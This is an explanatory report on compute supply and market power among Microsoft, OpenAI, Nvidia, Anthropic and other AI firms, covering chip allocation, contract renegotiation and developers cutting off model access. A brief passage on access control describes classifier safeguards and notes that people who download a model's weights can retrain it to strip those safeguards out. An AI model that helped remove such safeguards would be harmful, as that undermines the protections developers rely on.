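On 18 November Forbes, citing an unnamed source, reported that investors other than Microsoft hoped to make the new management's position untenable, partly by having Microsoft withhold cloud credits. Nadella publicly promised to maintain the partnership on Friday and again on Sunday, after the board had rejected Altman's return. Those promises would have weakened any private threat to cut OpenAI off.

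Microsoft could still have threatened the board privately. Murati testified that Nadella met the board, and according to Altman's texts, Nadella was in direct contact with D'Angelo. The CMA, which examined internal documents from both companies, found that Microsoft had "minimal direct communication" with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and other senior OpenAI staff. If Microsoft's executives did threaten the board with a cut-off, they most likely did so in one of those few exchanges or through Altman.

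In his best-known remark of the week, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning OpenAI. Some people heard this as a threat. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and a witness for Musk, took it to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Nadella explained in court that customers were asking what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. "Below" referred to Microsoft's computing, "around" to its own service for reaching OpenAI's models, and "above" to products such as Copilot, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

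His explanation fits the circumstances, because a company whose supplier is collapsing has to reassure its own customers. But the remark also signalled to OpenAI's directors that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. Microsoft's licence let it keep using OpenAI's existing models, so it could have withstood OpenAI's collapse. Former OpenAI staff at Microsoft could presumably have built on that technology too, whereas a new start-up would have needed its own licence.

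Microsoft's computing capacity helped in the same way. Nadella promised Altman's new team "the resources needed for their success", and the researchers would have believed him because they already trained their models on machines that Microsoft ran. The licence and the computers probably strengthened the job offer even if nobody threatened to withdraw them from OpenAI.

### Staff loyalty and the share sale

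OpenAI's employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The sale gave employees a strong reason to want the old management back, but it also made quitting expensive, because those who left for a new company might not have sold any shares. Microsoft's job offer, with its plan to match their unvested shares, would have made up for at least part of that loss, which made the sale easier to use as leverage against the board. The sale cannot explain everyone's behaviour, since Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not worried about losing his own stake.

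Some employees had grievances unrelated to shares. Their letter criticised how the board had removed Altman and complained that it had replaced Murati within two days. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. The directors had made these grievances worse by explaining little. Nadella said they never gave him a specific reason either, and he told the court that the affair was "amateur city".

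Toner partly blamed Murati. She testified that Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the dismissal, yet Murati would not tell her team so. If Murati had, some employees might have hesitated to sign. The board had already failed to persuade the company's employees before it had to decide about Microsoft's offer.

### What the British regulator concluded

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023 because Microsoft may have played an important part in Altman's return. British merger law distinguishes *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's policy, from *de facto control*, the ability to determine it. A move from the first to the second can count as a merger even if nobody buys more shares.

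In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. It described Microsoft in the November events as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that the staff had organised the letter and OpenAI's executives had also put pressure on the board. Toner's testimony under oath a year later broadly agrees with this.

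The CMA concluded that Microsoft's control over OpenAI's supply of computing gave it a way to exert "significant pressure". For instance, OpenAI had found it harder to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA cited a Microsoft strategy document from 25 August 2023, less than three months before the crisis, that discussed the supply of computing to OpenAI. The published decision blacks out what Microsoft was considering. The document is evidence that senior managers had thought of the supply as a source of bargaining power, but not that they used it that way in November.

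Early in the inquiry, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024 it described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs. By then OpenAI was renegotiating its contracts with Microsoft and stood to benefit if a regulator worried about them. Its earlier denial may have been just as self-interested, since OpenAI wanted to look independent soon after the crisis.

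The CMA's decision concerned the partnership "in its current form" and relied particularly on changes made two months earlier that had reduced OpenAI's dependence. The CMA did not rule that Microsoft lacked control in November 2023. It also did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, because it had no power to take the case further without a change of control.

### How OpenAI loosened the contract

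In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it gave up that right in July 2024. The changes to the contracts on computing and technology were more important.

| | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Azure only | Other suppliers if Microsoft declines, with exceptions mainly for research and training | Any supplier | Any supplier |
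| API access to OpenAI's models | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive, to 2032, including after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was ready to supply. The January 2025 changes let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. That summer, OpenAI also agreed to use Google's cloud.

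Microsoft's bargaining position was strongest in 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on its finishing the change by the end of the year. Unlike in November 2023, OpenAI had a deadline and Microsoft had a contractual power to refuse, through its veto over major decisions. OpenAI had already told the CMA in 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence.

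Microsoft and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company, a stake that People Matters put at about $135 billion, and its returns were no longer capped. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's access by itself. In return, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered new computing orders first. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, worth about 15 percent of what it had promised to spend on Azure.

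In February 2026 Amazon announced that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). It had less to gain from a lawsuit than before, because it now owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and would also profit from OpenAI's sales through Amazon.

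Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on 27 April 2026, and those terms appear to be still in force. Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud, and new products go there first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI may also sell all its products through other clouds. It pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit that The Information reported to be $38 billion. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

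OpenAI waited 14 months after the crisis for a contract that let it buy new computing capacity from suppliers other than Microsoft, and 29 months for one that let it sell all its products on any cloud. Losing a single supplier would now harm OpenAI less, although no competitor could quickly take over the work it runs on Azure.

These changes would not stop Microsoft, or any other rich company, from offering jobs to OpenAI's whole staff again. The main obstacle is the cost of matching employees' unvested shares, which has risen with OpenAI's valuation. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times as much as in the 2023 share sale.

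## Who gets scarce AI chips, and who decides

OpenAI outgrew what Microsoft was ready to supply, and other AI companies have had the same trouble with their suppliers. Since 2023, demand for advanced AI chips has generally exceeded what Nvidia, which designs most of them, could deliver.

A seller of scarce chips could raise its price until demand fell to match supply. Nvidia's prices are high, but not high enough to do that. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, recalled in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over dinner to take more of their money. When customers who can pay still have to wait, the seller decides who gets chips by choosing whose orders to fill first.

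A place near the front of the queue is therefore worth money. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and a buyer who can't get one would pay $40,000. A seller that moves a customer up the queue for 10,000 chips gives that customer an advantage worth about $100 million, which won't appear in either company's accounts.

### What a six-month delay costs

In another invented example, an AI lab has a building and electricity ready for 10,000 chips, but the chips arrive six months late. Six months is 4,380 hours, so the lab loses 43.8 million chip-hours. If training its next model takes 21.9 million chip-hours, a rival whose 10,000 chips arrived on time could train two such models before the lab started its first.

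Renting the missing capacity at $2 per chip-hour would cost $87.6 million, if that many chips were available. The lab keeps its $300 million in purchase money for longer, but at 5 percent interest that earns it only $7.5 million.

Once the chips arrive, the lab works as fast as its rival, but the supplier has left it 43.8 million chip-hours behind without refusing an order. To catch up within the next six months, the lab would immediately need another 10,000 chips from the same queue.

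### How Nvidia says it allocates, and what CoreWeave received

Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia allocates its chips fairly and tries not to send them to customers whose data centres are not ready. According to BTW Media, he denied favouring particular customers and offered those who were waiting other options, such as renting GPUs from cloud providers. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.)

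Readiness to install chips is a sensible test for who gets them, since chips are of no use in a warehouse. But it favours companies that already have buildings and power, and Nvidia can help a company get both by investing in it.

The cloud company CoreWeave benefited from early access to chips and from investment. It began in 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation and launched its cloud in 2020. Its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and by the end of that year it was running more than 250,000 GPUs. All of them were Nvidia's, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 share sale. It was among the first companies to run Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips on a large scale, and the first cloud to make systems built on the newer GB200 generally available. Later in 2025 CoreWeave announced it had deployed the next version, the GB300, and described this as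 part of its record of "first-to-market access".

Nvidia was also CoreWeave's shareholder and customer. It owned more than 5 percent of the company before the share sale and had paid it about $320 million for cloud services by the end of 2024, equal to about 15 percent of CoreWeave's revenue over 2023 and 2024. The same arrangement, valued at $6.3 billion, obliges Nvidia through 2032 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). In January 2026, Nvidia and CoreWeave announced that Nvidia had bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares.

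These commitments matter because CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy GPUs, and lenders take less risk when a rich company has promised to rent any capacity that other customers don't.

CoreWeave attributes its early start to engineering. It can have new chips working for customers as little as two weeks after they arrive, which would put it near the front under Huang's readiness test. But CoreWeave also says in its prospectus that it helps Nvidia "diversify their customer base", which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to help it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips but also design their own, so Nvidia gains from having a large cloud customer that doesn't. Both explanations are probably true, though outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

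Still, CoreWeave has little protection against Nvidia. It buys through individual purchase orders, and no long-term contract obliges its suppliers to keep delivering. It would struggle to switch to another chip designer because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs. If Nvidia asked for a favour, CoreWeave could hardly refuse, even without a threat.

Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, but it was renting Nvidia chips from a much smaller one, presumably because it could not get enough chips, buildings or power in time by itself.

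### The claims that Nvidia punishes disloyal customers

Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq (unrelated to Musk's Grok), told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that customers were afraid of Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his claim, companies kept quiet about meeting other chipmakers because they feared Nvidia would retaliate by delaying their shipments. Many of those he met told him that "if Nvidia were to hear that we were meeting, they would disavow it". A former vice president of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, then called Nvidia "the GPU cartel", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia is allegedly punishing customers with shipment delays*.

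Both men had worked for competitors of Nvidia. Ross was reporting what potential customers had told him about their fear of delays, and he did not identify a shipment that Nvidia had held back. His account is decent evidence that some buyers were afraid, but it does very little to show that Nvidia had given them reason to be.

The large clouds are a partial counterexample, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft openly develop their own AI chips and still receive Nvidia's. But Nvidia can't risk offending customers of that size, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would treat a company ordering 2,000 chips.

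Fear of retaliation could help Nvidia even if it has never punished anyone. A start-up loses almost nothing by avoiding a meeting with a rival chipmaker such as Groq, but a six-month delay in receiving Nvidia's chips could ruin it, so a cautious buyer would stay away even if it thought retaliation unlikely. Nvidia could reduce this fear by publishing its delivery times, although its customers might object to having their purchases revealed.

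### The investigations of Nvidia

Regulators can demand the order books that outsiders can't see. In 2024 journalists reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia made it hard to switch to other chips and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The investigation was still open in late October 2026, according to Hess's *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (2026).

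| Authority | Subject | Latest known step | Finding against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Treatment of customers and rivals, and two deals | Still investigating in autumn 2026 | None known |
| French competition authority | Practices in the graphics-card industry | Raid in September 2023; reports in July 2024 that it was preparing charges | None known |
| European Commission | Whether Nvidia ties GPUs to its other products | Informal questions in 2024 | None known |
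| China's market regulator | Whether Nvidia broke its promises about an acquisition | Preliminary finding in September 2025 | Preliminary: it broke the law |

The American inquiry has widened to Nvidia's deals. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and test AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* describes concerns that the purchase would give Nvidia control over an important distribution point. It also mentions pressure on customers.

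The department is also looking at Nvidia's 2025 deal with Groq, valued at $17 billion in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross without buying the company. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose that form to avoid an antitrust review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because of the deal, Ross, the best-known source of the retaliation claim, no longer competes with Nvidia. Investigators could still require him to give evidence, but he would be testifying about a company that had hired him.

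Nvidia's political position has become less secure. Huang resigned in November 2026, and senior Democrats in Congress then opened an inquiry into the Trump administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Semafor* that the antitrust case is one of three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia. Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) reported that criminal prosecution did not seem likely for now.

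China's finding concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, for about $7 billion. Chinese regulators approved the purchase in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. That condition was in effect a rule about allocation, and it is hard to reconcile with American export licences, which limit the chips Nvidia may sell to China. The regulator announced its preliminary finding during trade talks between the two countries, so it may have been a bargaining move. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. China does not appear to have announced a final decision on Nvidia.

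A US lawmaker alleges that Nvidia agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval for its purchase of Mellanox, according to Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*.

No authority is known to have found that Nvidia delayed a customer's chips as punishment. The French and European inquiries have produced little in public, and their length is not evidence that Nvidia is guilty.

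### The chips Musk moved from Tesla to X

Someone who controls several buyers can also decide which of them gets scarce chips. Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X* relayed a June 2024 CNBC report on internal Nvidia emails about Elon Musk's companies. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk had 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla sent to his social network X instead. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had on order for January and June. The swap delayed more than $500 million of processors for Tesla by months.

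Musk did not deny the swap. He replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on" and that they would have sat in a warehouse. By then, Tesla had almost finished a Texas factory extension that was to hold 50,000 H100s.

If Musk was right that the chips would have sat idle, Tesla lost little. If Tesla could have used them at once, it lost between about 9 million chip-hours (if all the replacements came in January) and 53 million (if they all came in June).

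Senator Elizabeth Warren did not believe Musk. In a letter to Tesla's chair, Warren (2024) pointed out that he had told shareholders in 2023 that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia would deliver it. In April 2024 he forecast that Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. Warren argued that he had either put a private company ahead of Tesla or exaggerated Tesla's AI projects to investors. Nvidia staff had also written in April that his public remarks about Tesla's AI spending conflicted with its bookings.

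Her objection is weaker on timing than on motive. Tesla could have wanted 50,000 more chips by December 2024 and still had nowhere to put 12,000 of them a year earlier. But even if Tesla had no room, its place in the queue was valuable, and Musk gave it to a company in which Tesla's shareholders had no stake. The reports mention nothing Tesla received in return except X's later places.

Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the board in June 2024 over his founding of xAI, which they called a competitor of Tesla. That September, xAI brought a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips online after 122 days of work, according to a post by Musk quoted in Fortune (2024).

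Nvidia played a small part in the episode. It carried out a swap requested by Elon Musk, who ran both customers, and the swap fitted Nvidia's stated policy of not sending chips where they can't be used. Tesla's board was better placed than Nvidia to object.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

Research teams inside an AI lab also compete for chips, and the lab's managers decide who gets them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman that November, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

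OpenAI's superalignment team never got near the promised 20% of the company's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

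Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing its creation. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI had never defined the promise precisely. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI had tripled its computing within a year, 5 percent of the July 2023 amount would be 1.7 percent of the new total, within the range that The New Yorker reported. If most of the computing was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not have broken its promise in the first.

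That defence is legalistic, though. OpenAI had advertised the 20 percent as a sign of how seriously it took the problem, and it dissolved the team before it could make up the difference in later years. The refused requests, which several people described independently, are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the disputed percentage.

The reason for the refusals is less certain. Five sources said access got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both may be right, since a team with no product to sell was always likely to lose out when chips were short.

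The team could not buy chips elsewhere. Its members could only change employers, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

### Clouds that serve their own products first

Microsoft has been unusually open about its order of priority. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to its research and product teams, and that Azure's customers get what remains. Azure grew by 39 percent, and she said it would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the GPUs that came into service in the previous two quarters.

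This small difference must understate how much the shortage affected customers who wanted GPUs, because Hood gave 40 percent as a minimum and much of Azure's revenue comes from services that need no GPUs. Some of those customers were competing with Copilot, which got chips before they did. Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason for this, since it can earn more from a chip that runs its own software than from one it rents out. Nothing Hood said suggests that it singled out rivals.

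Amazon's record is more mixed, because it did not always put itself first. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Amazon's retail division had run short of GPUs the year before and had set up a central system to ration them among its projects. In November 2025 the same outlet reported that Bedrock, Amazon's service for businesses that use AI models, had too little capacity for some customers. Epic Games had moved a $10 million Fortnite project to Google's cloud because Amazon could not give it enough capacity. Epic had a good alternative because it needed a modest amount of computing and Google had some to spare.

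Customers can protect themselves by reserving capacity. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for a minimum amount whether or not they use it. Such a contract gives the customer a legal right to capacity, but a small company may be unable to afford years of payments for chips it might not need. CoreWeave also has no matching guarantee from its own suppliers, so a customer may end up with a claim for damages instead of computing capacity.

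### How much Google's and Amazon's chips help

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Both chips can do the most demanding AI work. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The same month Amazon opened a group of data centres for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium chips. In February 2026 OpenAI committed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of its investment deal with Amazon. It had already agreed to install hundreds of thousands of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, with a total capacity of about six gigawatts, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. OpenAI announced the AMD deal on television, and AMD gave it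 the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares as it carried out the plan.

These alternatives probably help the largest labs get better terms from Nvidia. In November 2025, less than a month after Anthropic announced its TPU deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may have wanted to invest anyway, but it would have had less need to court Anthropic if it could have threatened it with delays.

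Labs still can't switch to the new chips quickly. AMD's first deliveries to OpenAI were due in the second half of 2026, at least nine months after the agreement. A lab also has to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which can take a skilled team months. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips, and on the same few companies for memory. If TSMC has no spare capacity, a customer that Nvidia turns away will also have to wait for Google's chips.

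Switching can also replace one powerful supplier with another. Labs get TPUs and Trainium mostly by renting them from Google and Amazon, which also sell their own AI models. Nvidia sells to any cloud that will buy, so a lab using its chips can change clouds without rewriting much of its software. A lab that has adapted its models to Trainium depends on Amazon for both the chips and the data centers. Anthropic reduces this risk by using all three kinds of chip, but few companies can afford the engineers and contracts this requires.

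A small lab rarely buys directly from Nvidia, and if one cloud turns it away, it can usually rent the same GPUs from another, though it may have to pay more. The companies that depend most on Nvidia are clouds like CoreWeave, which need large numbers of the newest chips and have customers who won't accept any others.

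## AI developers withdrawing their models from customers and rivals

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop every product built on that model within minutes, whereas a chip supplier can delay a customer's next order but the chips it has already delivered keep working. The AI developer's customers can often recover more easily than the chip supplier's, though, because several developers sell similar models.

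### How far a developer's control reaches

With API access, a customer's software sends each request to the developer's servers with a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The developer can end access by cancelling the key, slow it by lowering the account's usage limit, or filter requests by checking each one. Anthropic checks requests with small AI systems called classifiers. When they block a request to its Fable 5 model, the servers pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

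In June 2026 the US government, worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, ordered the company to deny that model and its sister model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message a minute later, less than five hours after the order.

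A developer has less control over copies of its model that run on other companies' machines. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, but it promised only to act as quickly as possible on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

| Where the model runs | Can the developer end access? | Can it slow or filter use? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
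| A cloud provider's servers | Usually with the provider's help | Partly, depending on the arrangement |
| A customer's isolated network, such as the classified military systems that run Claude | Perhaps not without the customer | Mostly through training and safeguards built in beforehand |
| Any computer, from downloaded weights | No | No, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards |

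A developer that publishes a model's weights can still withhold its next model, so users may fall behind even though they keep the current one. They also need computers to run the model, which makes them more dependent on cloud and chip suppliers.

### Windsurf and the OpenAI takeover that failed

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. In spring 2025 news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June Windsurf announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for three Claude models. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), and less than five days according to the industry site The State of AI.

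Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other suppliers, but not enough. It removed the three models from its free and trial plans unless users supplied their own key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it for each use. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make it a more attractive substitute.

These workarounds show that Anthropic was refusing to supply Windsurf but would still supply its users. But a user who moved from Windsurf's flat rate to Anthropic's metered prices could pay far more. Windsurf's Akshat Agarwal said users of other tools with metered prices had reported spending the price of a monthly Windsurf subscription in a couple of hours.

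Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and added that Anthropic was short of computing power.

The capacity shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to restrict Windsurf. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot appeared to have direct access from the first day, while Windsurf had none, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf also said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Most likely, Anthropic had to limit some customers' access and included Windsurf because of OpenAI's bid for the company.

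OpenAI's takeover then fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's founders and license its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. On 14 July Cognition promised Windsurf's users full access to the latest Claude models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By 23 July, about seven weeks after the cut-off, paying users again had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic no longer had a reason to refuse, because Windsurf's new owner was already its customer.

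Agarwal said that usage had not dropped significantly in the meantime, though getting Claude back was users' "#1 request and frustration", according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). A company that has just changed hands has a strong incentive to say its users stayed. The American Bazaar mentions a developer who left for Cursor to get Claude 4, but one departure doesn't contradict a claim about overall usage.

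### Rivals as customers

WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that August that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5.

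WIRED's sources described a different use, saying OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding, creative writing and handling dangerous requests. OpenAI called such testing standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Both accounts may be accurate, since some OpenAI staff could have been writing code with Claude while others tested it. Nulty promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but Anthropic did not explain to WIRED how that would work. Testing a rival's model is hard to separate from competing with it, because a developer that finds the model better at some task will try to catch up. OpenAI lost a convenient way to measure itself against Claude, but its products did not depend on Anthropic.

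In January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's xAI found that they could no longer use Claude in Cursor, a code editor made by a third company. VentureBeat reported that xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote to them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors.

By May Anthropic needed computing capacity from Musk. It rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from his company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Gergely, in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, found this ironic because Musk had earlier called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil".

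OpenAI took a similar step against Musk's companies that August, but gave much longer notice. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying it on 12 November, and said it would not provide new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI argues that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It alleges that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the network. It also cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through *distillation* (training one model on another's output).

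OpenAI also had commercial reasons. The research firm IDC (2026) pointed out that the decision would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, by removing a leading alternative. The contract may partly explain the timing, because it gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after Cursor changed hands. A supplier with such a deadline has to give notice or lose the right to cancel, even if it would rather negotiate.

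OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the newest ones. OpenAI said the deal also strengthened protections on how customers may use its models' output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). If those protections are substantial, the announced cut-off ended as successful coercion would, with better terms for OpenAI.

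Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August notice by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Fourteen months earlier, Anthropic had dropped Windsurf because a rival was about to buy it. Cursor now belonged to a rival too, but that rival was also renting Anthropic a data centre, which gave Anthropic good reason to stay on friendly terms.

### Blocks on Chinese users

OpenAI did not officially offer its API in mainland China, but developers there used it anyway. In late June 2024 some of them received emails warning that OpenAI would block traffic from unsupported places. The block was to begin on 9 July, about two weeks later. Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from OpenAI's list of supported places, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*.

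Chinese developers immediately competed for the customers OpenAI was turning away. Baidu offered 50 million free tokens (the short pieces of text suppliers use to measure usage), Tencent 100 million and Zhipu 150 million, according to the Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*. Daily Sabah (2024) reported that Alibaba's cloud division offered free tokens and help with switching. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reported similar offers from nearly ten other developers.

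The offers are good evidence that substitutes existed, but they don't show how many customers accepted them or how well the new models worked. Some companies may have kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, a route that Chinese industry insiders suggested at the time.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic, which already barred customers in China, also barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operated. The rule includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. A Singapore subsidiary that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company would therefore lose access, even though Singapore is a supported region.

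OpenAI had already blocked China in 2024, but Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's restriction was new because it depended on who owned the customer. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also worried that these firms would distil its models and compete with American companies, so its security argument and its business interest both supported the restriction.

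An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a geographical one. Anthropic can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, although users can disguise their location. The request doesn't show who owns the company that sent it, so Anthropic has to rely on company records and on what customers and resellers tell it. A determined buyer can put several firms between itself and the account.

### Subscriptions and other companies' tools

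Anthropic sells Claude to individuals for a flat monthly fee and to developers at metered API prices. Some outside tools, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, let subscribers use their flat-fee plans by disguising requests as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic blocked this on 9 January 2026. The blog Garry's List called the decision anti-competitive and complained that tools broke overnight without warning.

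Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said outside tools caused bugs that Anthropic could not diagnose. He also said the company had banned some accounts by mistake and was restoring them.

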